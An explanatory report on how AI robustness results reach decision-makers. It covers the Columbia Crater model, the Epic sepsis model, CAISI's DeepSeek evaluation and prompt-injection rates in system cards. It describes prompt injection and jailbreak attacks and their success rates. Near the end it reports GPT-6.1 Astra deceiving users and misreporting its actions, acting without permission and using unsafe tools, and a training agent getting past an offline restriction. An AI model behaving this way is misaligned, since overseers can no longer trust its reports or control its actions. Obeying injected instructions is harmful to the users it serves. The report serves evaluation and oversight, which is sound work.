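A result reported only once is a problem because nobody has checked it. Where several organisations reported the same measurement, 94 of 181 groups of scores (51.9%) differed by more than 5% of the scale. This doesn't mean that half of all unchecked results are wrong, because people may be more likely to repeat a test whose result they doubt, and on a test with 100 questions, a five-point difference can easily arise by chance. The website now lists the share of disagreements between organisations as 21%.

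Readers looking for robustness results can filter the benchmarks by category. An AI model first assigned the categories using only the benchmarks' names, and people then checked them. The model initially put JudgeBench, which tests AI models that grade answers, under law. Even with correct labels, an empty category does not show that a model is untested, because the collection may be missing results.

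### What officials and buyers can ask for

The EvalEval Coalition's *Evaluation Cards for Policymakers*, a short guide to using this evidence, advises officials assessing a model to check how many of its scores have full documentation, who reported them and which risks the tests covered. Officials may then say that the collection contains no robustness tests for the model, but should not call a model the safest, because the website does not certify models.

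The guide goes too far when it describes an undisclosed detail as a claim that someone intentionally did not make. *Evaluation Cards* itself accepts that evaluators may omit a detail because they never recorded it, and the website's software can miss one that a developer did publish. An official who finds a gap should ask the developer about it before drawing a conclusion.

An official cannot learn from the guide or the website whether a score is good enough. The researchers leave that judgement out because it depends on the use and the country, so an official or buyer still needs an acceptance criterion for the system they are considering.

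Staufer and colleagues examined 21 governance frameworks, including laws and companies' own safety policies, and found that most lacked guidance on how to report evaluations rigorously. The EU's AI Act does set some requirements for high-risk systems. Under the Act, the provider is the company that supplies a system, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it.

Article 13 requires the provider to supply instructions for use. These must state the level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the provider has tested and the deployer can expect, along with any known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect it. Where appropriate, they must also describe how well the system performs for particular groups of people. Article 15 requires the instructions to include the accuracy metrics. It also requires the system to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and to resist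 attempts by outsiders to change how it behaves.

If the provider of the X-ray classifier knows that blur makes it miss more cases of pneumonia, the instructions should say so. But the two articles do not explicitly require a table of failure rates by condition and severity, so a provider might write only that "performance may decline on images of poor quality". Regulators or courts may decide that this is too vague, but a hospital should not wait for their decision before asking how many cases the classifier misses at each level of blur.

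The provider's duty is also to the deployer as an organisation, so a hospital's imaging specialists may fully understand the instructions while the executive who approves the purchase never sees them.

These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that came into force in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as the National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date is for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment. The later one is for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, which would probably include the X-ray classifier if it counts as a medical device. The insurer's claim reader may never fall under these duties, because the Act's list covers risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance, not copying details from claim forms.

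### Caveats that a summary can lose

Article 13 requires the instructions to be both "concise" and "complete", but a short summary may leave out a caveat that should have changed the reader's mind. Two people interviewed by Crisan and colleagues worried that too much guidance on safety and ethics would give readers a false sense of security.

A fixed space for one "main caveat" does not solve this when every buyer gets the same summary, because the most important caveat depends on the reader. Office B's manager most needs the warning about handwriting. Handwriting is rare at office A, so it is more useful for its manager to know that almost half of the errors will be on clean scans, where staff are least likely to look for them.

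Defenders of summaries can reply that people also miss caveats in long documents, because few finish them. One expert in the interviews asked how many people would read a whole model card in advance while doing their jobs. An analyst said they would lose patience after 30 to 40 seconds if they had to work to find what they wanted. At about 240 words a minute, they would have read only 120 to 160 words by then. A good summary should therefore be compared with the small part of the full report that a busy person would read.

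The Evaluation Cards website puts the details one click away, which helps readers who already suspect a problem. But a reader who sees a single score and no sign of disagreement has no reason to click, so any caveat that could change the decision should appear in the summary.

The tester can decide where to put each caveat by asking whether it might change a manager's choice. At office B, the estimate of 36 errors per 1,000 forms assumes that staff will read 500 of them. A manager who cannot spare the staff would choose differently, so the assumption belongs beside the estimate. The formula for the confidence intervals can go in an appendix.

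Whether other caveats belong in the summary depends on the options the manager is considering, so the tester has to know those options before writing it. For example, if all the faint scans in the test came from one scanner, that matters to an office that wants the model to read faint scans from a different machine, but not to one that will give every faint scan to a clerk.

### When publishing a weakness does harm

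A full account of a system's weaknesses can also help people who want to exploit them. If the claim reader's developer published the hidden text that turns £450 into £4,500, any fraudster could copy it. Even a table of attack success rates could help a fraudster. If hidden texts work on an average of 1% of independent attempts, a fraudster would need 69 attempts for at least an even chance of success. If the table shows that one type works on 10% of attempts, a fraudster who uses that type needs only seven.

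Most managers need to know how often attacks succeeded, how many the tester tried, what protections were in place and whether the developer has fixed the problem. They do not need the text of the attacks. Staufer and colleagues suggest redacting sensitive details, and the reporting framework in *Evaluation Cards* mentions other options, such as representative samples and controlled access. The developer could publish the overall success rate, give buyers the breakdown by type of attack in confidence, and show the texts only to the security staff who have to block them.

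Accidental failures are usually safer to publish than working attacks. A fraudster might submit handwritten forms hoping the model will misread an amount in their favour, but cannot control what it reads. The insurer's staff need the failure rate on handwriting to decide which forms to read themselves.

Developers can also use security as an excuse to hide results that are merely embarrassing. Staufer and colleagues point out that companies under evaluation have strong incentives to influence what appears in the report. A redacted report should therefore state what kind of information is missing and why. An independent reviewer who has read the full version should confirm that the missing parts would not change the report's conclusions. The developer can also publish a digital fingerprint of the full report, which would reveal any later alteration but not bad results left out before the fingerprint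 was made.

Honest reporting can cost a developer sales. A company that publishes a 40% failure rate on handwriting may lose a contract to a rival that never tested handwriting. The Evaluation Cards website tries to reduce the advantage of not testing by showing which information is missing beside the published results. But it does not penalise anyone for the gaps, so its effect depends on whether buyers notice and care about them.

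Rewarding complete reports can encourage developers to present thorough documentation as proof of a good evaluation, which *Evaluation Cards* warns against as "safetywashing". A developer who fills in every field for an easy test on clean scans could appear more open than a rival who reports a few incomplete results on handwriting.

A buyer with enough bargaining power can avoid much of this by asking every supplier for the same tests. The insurer could send each supplier the same 200 forms in each of its four conditions, without the correct answers, and count the errors itself. A supplier that hadn't mentioned handwriting would gain no advantage from the omission, and no supplier would have to publish its failure rates.

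## Cases in which robustness findings reached decision-makers

Organisations rarely publish what their managers saw before a decision. The fullest record comes from outside AI, from the investigation into the space shuttle Columbia, which broke up while returning to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing its seven astronauts. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) draws on engineers' slides, emails and recordings of meetings to show how managers lost sight of the limits of an engineering model. The AI cases below include many test figures but much less evidence of how anyone used them.

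### Columbia and the Crater model

About 82 seconds after Columbia's launch on 16 January, insulating foam broke off its fuel tank and hit the left wing. Boeing engineers estimated the foam's size and speed from film of the launch. They then used a formula called Crater to predict how deep it had gone into the tiles that protect the shuttle from the heat of re-entry:

p = 0.0195 × (L/d)^0.45 × d × ρ^0.27 × (V − V*)^(2/3) / (S^(1/4) × ρₜ^(1/6)).

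Here p is the depth, L, d and ρ are the foam's length, diameter and density, and V is its speed towards the tile. V* is the speed needed to break the tile's coating, and S and ρₜ are the tile's strength and density. The constant 0.0195 is empirical. Anyone can put a large piece of foam into the formula and get an answer, but the answer is only as good as the tests behind it, and those used small pieces. The board compared the two:

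| Property | Range in which Crater was valid | Columbia's foam |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | Up to 3 cubic inches | 1,200 cubic inches |
| Diameter | 0.4 to 2 inches | 6 inches |
| Density | 1 to 3 pounds per cubic foot | 2.4 pounds per cubic foot |
| Speed | Up to 810 feet per second | About 700 feet per second |

The foam's density and speed were unremarkable, but its volume was 400 times that of the largest piece tested. During the flight, the engineers' highest estimate of its volume was 1,920 cubic inches, 640 times that of the largest test piece.

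Crater predicted a hole deeper than the tile, which would have exposed the shuttle's aluminium frame to extreme heat. The engineers discounted this because Crater had overestimated the damage in tests with small projectiles, and because the formula ignored the stronger lower layer of each tile. The second reason was fair, though they couldn't tell from it how much damage to subtract. For the first, they applied a finding about small debris to something hundreds of times larger. The robustness claim "Crater is conservative" left out the size of the debris used in the tests.

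The engineer who ran the formula had used it only twice before and had reservations about using it here. He did not consult the more experienced Boeing team in California that had done this work until then.

### What the slide said and who saw it

The engineers put their review of the test data on a slide titled "Review Of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration". The board printed a critique of the slide by Edward Tufte, a Yale expert on presenting information. The right-hand column below is a plainer version of the same points.

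| Wording on the slide | What a manager needed to know |
|---|---|
| "Indicates Conservatism" | Crater overestimated the damage from pieces of up to 3 cubic inches |
| "it is possible at sufficient mass and velocity" | A large or fast enough piece of foam can break through and damage the tiles |
| "significantly outside of test database" | This piece may be 640 times as large as any we tested |

The slide's title gave the reassuring conclusion first. The evidence that the foam was far outside the tests came at the bottom, after a series of statements about small projectiles, and readers had to divide 1,920 by 3 to see how far outside it was. The slide spread 11 short sentences over six levels of headings and bullet points, which made this limit of the tests look like a minor detail.

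The slide's vocabulary was also unclear. "Significant" or "significantly" appeared five times, describing in one place an effect in the small-scale tests, in another a 640-fold difference in size, and elsewhere damage that could kill the crew. The word "it" in the second row of the table referred to damage to the tiles, but readers had to infer this.

Tufte suggested a different title, "Review of Test Data Indicates Irrelevance of Two Models", which is more accurate, but a busy manager might still miss the point. "We cannot tell from our tests how badly this foam damaged the tiles" would have been harder to misread.

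The senior managers probably did not see the bad slide at the meeting where they discussed the damage, which weakens the argument that it doomed the shuttle. On the morning of 24 January the engineers briefed Don McCormack, who managed the room of technical staff supporting the mission. The briefing lasted 40 minutes, and people who could not find a seat lined the hallway. The engineers stressed how uncertain they were, including about Crater, and concluded that their limited analysis did not show a threat to the flight.

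An hour later McCormack summarised this for the Mission Management Team in about three minutes, without the charts. According to the transcript in Spaceflight Now's *Initial Foam Strike Identification*, which reproduces part of the board's report, he described Crater as the engineers' "official evaluation tool". He said there was a lot of uncertainty about how big the debris was, where it had hit and at what angle. He did not say that the tool had never been tested on anything near that size. The chair, Linda Ham, asked whether the damage would only mean repairs after landing, and he agreed. The official minutes did not mention the debris.

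The engineers' caveat about Crater was therefore included in the first briefing, though badly presented, and then dropped. A better slide might have helped McCormack notice it, but a rule requiring the tested range to be reported with the result would have protected it more reliably.

Even if the managers had heard "640 times", they might not have reconsidered. Two days before the briefing, managers had turned down engineers' requests for images of the wing from military or other outside sources. Ham had said on 21 January that she didn't think there was much anyone could do about any damage. The board disagreed and described how a rescue or repair might have worked. Ham did ask what McCormack meant when he mentioned "significant tile damage", so a concrete warning might at least have prompted questions.

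The slide was also about the wrong part of the wing. According to the board's findings on Spaceflight Now, the foam critically damaged the wing's leading edge, which was made of carbon panels instead of tiles. The engineers had assessed those panels with a similar formula that had been tested only with ice. It predicted that debris would break through at angles above 15 degrees, and in one scenario the foam hit at 21 degrees. Because foam is less dense than ice, the engineers judged that it would not get through, though some were uncomfortable with that judgement. The board found that nobody fully explained these assumptions to the managers, and even a flawless slide about tiles would not have informed them.

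The engineers also had to show that they needed images before they could get any, but they could not show how bad the damage was without images. A manager at the insurer would create the same problem by refusing to pay for a handwriting test until someone proves that the claim reader performs poorly on handwriting.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic, a US supplier of hospital record systems, sells a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis and can alert staff when the score is high. Hundreds of US hospitals installed it.

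Epic developed the first version of its sepsis model on about 405,000 patient encounters from three health systems. In its documentation, Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Wong and colleagues tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's health system and found an AUC of 0.63. At the alert threshold they used, the model caught 33% of the patients with sepsis, and 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*, a later review, describes this accuracy as lower than previously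 reported.

A hospital executive would have struggled to get from an AUC to any of the figures that affect the wards. In every 1,000 stays at Michigan:

- about 66 patients had sepsis;
- the model flagged about 181 patients;
- about 22 of those flagged had sepsis;
- the model missed the other 44.

A flagged patient was less than twice as likely to have sepsis as the average patient. An executive can't tell from an AUC of 0.8, which sounds like a good grade, how many alerts the nurses will have to answer, because that depends on the alert threshold and on how common sepsis is.

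The gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures could exist even if Epic measured well. Hospitals treat different patients and record different things, and studies may define sepsis or its onset differently. Whatever the cause, the hospitals needed to know how the model would perform on their own patients. According to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, health systems commonly install such tools without checking this.

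All of that is now history, because Epic has since released a second version. Its results look much better, at least at first.

| Version and study | What the study counted | AUC | Flags or alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, Wong and colleagues | Hospital stays | 0.63 | 12% |
| Second, *Multicenter Prospective Validation* | 227,091 stays in four health systems | 0.82 to 0.92 | Low |
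| Second, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation* | Hospital stays | 0.86 | 14.5% |
| Second, same study | Individual predictions | 0.62 | About 4% |

The last two rows come from *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, which analysed the same model in two ways. The model updates a patient's score throughout the stay. When the researchers gave each stay one result, the AUC was 0.86. When they judged every prediction separately, it fell to 0.62, and there were about 24 false alerts for each true one. A manager deciding how many nurses are needed to respond to the alerts needs the results for individual predictions.

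The table also shows that a higher AUC may do little to reduce the proportion of false alarms. Between the first and third rows, the AUC rises from 0.63 to 0.86, but the share of flagged patients who have sepsis rises only from 12% to 14.5%. The comparison is rough because the hospitals and thresholds differ. But sepsis is uncommon, so even a model that ranks patients well will raise many false alarms if it is set to catch most cases.

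The multicentre study also found that results varied a great deal between institutions. Its advice to validate the model locally, silence some of the alerts and plan how staff will handle false alarms is more useful to a hospital than another average result.

The validation studies compare the model's scores with patients' diagnoses, so they do not show what executives saw when they approved the model, or whether an AUC of 0.63 would have deterred them. They also cannot establish that Epic rebuilt the model because of Wong and colleagues' study. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, a study of two public emergency departments in Houston, does cite the Michigan figures of 33% and 12% as grounds for testing the model in more places.

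### The US evaluation of DeepSeek

In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, evaluated models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, aimed at a wide audience, warned of possible risks to application developers, consumers and national security. According to CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*, the evaluation compared three DeepSeek models with GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks.

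Two of the results concerned attacks. In agent hijacking, also called prompt injection, someone hides hostile instructions in material that the model reads, such as an email or a web page. In jailbreaking, a user tries to get the model to comply with a request it should refuse. BABL AI's *U.S. Evaluation Finds China's DeepSeek AI Models Lagging, Risky* reports the results for DeepSeek's R1-0528:

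| Attack | DeepSeek R1-0528 | US models | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacking | No rate given | No rate given | 12 | Unknown |
| Jailbreaking | 94% | 8% | About 12 | 86 points |

The two ratios are almost the same, but the second row is much more useful to a reader. For hijacking, a ratio of 12 could mean rates of 12% and 1%, or 96% and 8%. If the insurer faced 100 such attacks, the DeepSeek model would let through 11 more than the alternative in the first case and 88 more in the second. From the ratio alone, a reader can tell only that the US models' average was at most about 8.3%, since 12 times anything higher would exceed 100%.

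Even the jailbreaking ratio depends on whether a writer counts refusals or compliance. The US models refused malicious requests about 15 times as often as DeepSeek's (92% against 6%), but counting compliance gives a different ratio. Readers therefore need both rates, just as they need absolute as well as relative risks in medicine.

The findings became vaguer as people repeated them. BABL AI kept the specific figures (12, 94% and 8%). Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek* described the models as "far more vulnerable to hijacking and jailbreaking". South China Morning Post's *Tech war* (2025) put "security risk" in its headline and said the report described Chinese models as "adversary AI". NIST was similarly vague in a later page on agent hijacking, which described DeepSeek's models as more vulnerable than leading US ones. None of these statements contradicts the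 results, but a buyer who reads only the last two cannot tell whether the gap is large enough to matter.

The evaluation is open to reasonable objections because CAISI belongs to the US government and the evaluation served a national plan meant to keep American AI ahead. In the terms Staufer and colleagues use for audit reports, this is a fact about integrity that readers should know. It doesn't make the figures wrong, and because DeepSeek publishes its models for anyone to download, independent testers can check the results in ways they couldn't if the models were available only through their developer.

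That openness raises another objection, about the comparison with US models. A company that wants to run a model on its own computers cannot choose GPT-5 or Opus 4. Its realistic US alternative in this evaluation was gpt-oss, which OpenAI also lets people download. The company cannot learn how the two downloadable models compare from an average over all the US models. It would also need to test the model with the filters it would use in practice.

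The damage a hijacked model can do also depends on what actions it can take. In CAISI's simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing messages, ran malware and stole data. The insurer's claim-reading model has no email account and can only copy fields into a database, so the same rate of hijacking would lead to wrong amounts being recorded rather than passwords being stolen.

It is unclear whether any agency or company changed its plans because of the figures. BABL AI reports that use of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025, but that growth came before the evaluation, so it doesn't show whether buyers ignored the findings. The models are now old, and a buyer today would need new tests.

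### Prompt injection in system cards

Developers often release a model with a system card, a long document that describes the model and the tests they ran. Anthropic's recent cards report how often prompt injection succeeds after one attempt and after many. The figures below come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, VentureBeat's coverage of Opus 4.6, and Schneier's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). The last column shows what the repeated-attempts formula would predict if attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed.

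| Model and test | One attempt | Several attempts | Prediction if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
| Opus 4.5, same benchmark | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Opus 4.6, operating a screen, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | Almost 100% |
| Opus 4.8, newer benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% after 15 | 7% |
| Opus 5, newer benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3% |

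Fewer than one in 20 single attempts against Opus 4.5 succeeded, but an attacker allowed 100 attempts got through 63% of the time. A buyer who saw only the single-attempt rate would badly underestimate the risk from a persistent attacker.

The formula would instead have led the buyer to overestimate the risk. It predicts that at least one of 100 attempts will almost certainly succeed, but all 100 failed in 37% of cases. The attempts were probably not independent, because the model is weak in some situations and very hard to attack in others. Developers therefore need to measure the success rate over repeated attempts instead of calculating it from the rate for a single attempt.

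Results for Opus 4.6 suggest that its resistance to prompt injection depends partly on the environment. In one restricted coding environment, no attack succeeded in 200 attempts, even without safeguards. When the model operated a computer through its screen, 78.6% of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt without safeguards, and 57.1% with them. An executive who asked only whether Opus 4.6 resists prompt injection could truthfully be told either 0% or 78.6%, depending on which environment the answer described.

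OpenAI reported much less. A comparison by VentureBeat covers Anthropic's card for Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's for GPT-5.5, both from spring 2026:

| | Anthropic, Opus 4.8 | OpenAI, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Where the model met the attacks | Tools, coding, operating a computer, browsing | Connectors, which link it to outside services |
| Attacks | A benchmark, an attack tool and a browser test | Known attacks |
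| Repeated attempts | Up to 100 or 200, depending on the test | None, a single score |

A single score on known attacks gives a buyer little idea of what happens when an attacker keeps trying or invents a new attack. NIST warns that a system that resists known attacks may still fall to others, and that tests have to adapt. OpenAI's score and one of Anthropic's also measure different things, so comparing them is not a valid way to rank the two models.

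For a comparison, readers have to turn to Anthropic's card for Opus 5, which also reports results for rival models. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Schneier repeats both the rates and the multiple, so a reader can see that an attacker's chance of success is 18 percentage points higher against Sol than against Opus 5, as well as ten times as high.

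Anthropic gains from that comparison, so a buyer should ask who designed the test. According to TechFeed, Anthropic developed the benchmark with the security firm Gray Swan, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). The involvement of two government bodies makes a rigged test less likely, but one developer may still have had more practice against this kind of attack than another.

The same benchmark replaced an older one on which Claude models had nearly reached the best possible score. The 63% for Opus 4.5 is for 100 attempts on the old test, and the 2.0% for Opus 5 is for 15 attempts on the new one, so the two figures are not comparable. A board member who kept last year's slide might still compare them and conclude that the risk had fallen by a factor of 30. A fair comparison is between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, which shows a smaller fall, from 5.5% to 2.0%.

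Success against one kind of attack can also be reported as a broader claim. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* bases its headline on 129 browser scenarios in which no attack succeeded. If those scenarios were independent and typical of real attacks, the true attack success rate could still be as high as 2.3%. The result also applies to Anthropic's own software, so a company that builds a browser agent on Opus 5 without the same safeguards cannot assume it will get 0%. The article mentions the 2.0% rate from the wider test, but a manager who forwards only the headline passes on the word "solved" without that figure.

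Detailed reporting can bring a developer bad publicity. In the title of its comparison, VentureBeat reported that Anthropic's browser agent was hijacked 31% of the time before safeguards engaged. Nobody could have written such a title about Google's models, because Google had published no prompt-injection results for them. A manager who skims the news could easily conclude that the developer with the most published tests has the least secure model.

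The cards for Opus 4.6 and 4.8 run to more than 200 pages each, so most executives will read the summary at most. The summary of Anthropic's card for Sonnet 5 mentions improved "misuse robustness" alongside "a few minor regressions in prefill and harmful-system-prompt susceptibility". Prefill means that someone else writes the beginning of the model's answer, and a harmful system prompt gives the model harmful standing instructions. A non-specialist would not know that, and could not tell how small the "minor" regressions are. A more useful sentence explains that in some coding tests the model refuses malicious requests more reliably than its predecessor but also refuses more legitimate ones, which gives the reader the drawback as well as the benefit.

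The insurer could choose the figure that fits its defences. If it blocks a sender after five suspicious forms, it needs the rate after five attempts, and a card that gives results for one and 15 attempts at least shows the range in which that rate falls. If senders can open new accounts freely, the insurer should use the rate for the highest number of attempts on the card and treat it as a minimum.

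### Expert hours

AISI also measures safeguards by how long skilled people need to defeat them. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) describes tests of safeguards against biological misuse on two models released six months apart. AISI's experts looked for a universal jailbreak, one that works across a wide range of harmful requests. They needed about 10 minutes for the earlier model and more than seven hours for the later one, roughly 40 times as long.

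A non-specialist can understand robustness measured in hours of work without training. Safes have long had similar ratings, based on how many minutes an expert with tools needs to get in. Hours of work can also be converted into money, unlike an attack success rate.

If an expert attacker charges £100 an hour to find hidden text that makes the claim reader turn £450 into £4,500, a 10-minute search costs about £17 and a seven-hour search costs £700. The safeguard is about 40 times as strong in the second case, but a fraudster still makes more than £3,000 on the first claim. If the text works again, the second claim costs almost nothing. The insurer needs to compare the hours an attack takes with what the attacker stands to gain, and to find out how quickly it would notice and block a text that works.

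The number of hours needed to find a jailbreak depends heavily on who is searching. A different team might have needed two hours or 20, and a team with better tools or more knowledge of the safeguards would be faster. A single search reveals little about that variation. If a team gives up without finding a jailbreak, the report should state this, because "no jailbreak in 40 hours" is only a lower limit on the time that team would need and doesn't prove that no jailbreak exists. The report should also state how many people took part.

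Hours also don't measure how often a successful attack works, or how many ordinary users will get a harmful answer by accident. An organisation worried about determined criminals might give priority to the hours, but one worried about careless customers would learn more from a failure rate on ordinary requests.

### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

Outsiders know more about the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra than about its test results, the reverse of the other AI cases. On 28 September 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release the model in October, and Reuters relayed the report. OpenAI had intended to put the model into ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, to carry out long tasks with little human help.

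OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because, according to its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its scope and authorisation (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). It also fell short in how it told users about the work it had done. In tests, it was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes did not accurately disclose its actions. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that it sometimes carried on without asking permission or used outside tools when that was unsafe.

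The model had also become less prone to "model laziness", or giving up when a task became hard, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*. Persistence and overstepping may well be connected, since a model that keeps trying is more likely to try something it should not. In a composite score, the gain in persistence might have offset the loss in control. Jain's account suggests that OpenAI looked at the results separately and that one was enough to stop the release.

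That is how an acceptance criterion should work, but the reports don't give enough detail to confirm it. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* says the model did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, but doesn't name them. None of these accounts gives a failure rate, the number of tests or the threshold OpenAI had set, so "more deceptive" could mean that misreporting rose from 0.1% of tasks to 0.2%, or from 10% to 30%.

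They also do not establish that OpenAI set the standard before it saw the results. On 20 September an agent in training had got past a restriction meant to keep it offline, and OpenAI had then paused much of the work on its most capable models. Mint reports that the agent was not GPT-6.1 Astra, but the incident may have made executives less willing to accept a result they would have tolerated in the spring.

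Some readers may confuse these unpublished results with public ones for the model's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had already released. AISI found that GPT-6 Astra was more likely than earlier models to carry out unauthorised attacks in a simulation. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026) gives the rate as 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI tested a pre-release version with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, so the figure does not describe the product that customers use. It also cannot explain the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra, though Mint discusses both in the same article.

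OpenAI could make its decision much easier to assess without helping attackers. For each of the two evaluations, it could publish what counted as a failure, the old and new models' failure rates with uncertainty intervals, and the limit it had set. Companies that buy its next model could then ask for the same figures and check whether the limit had changed.
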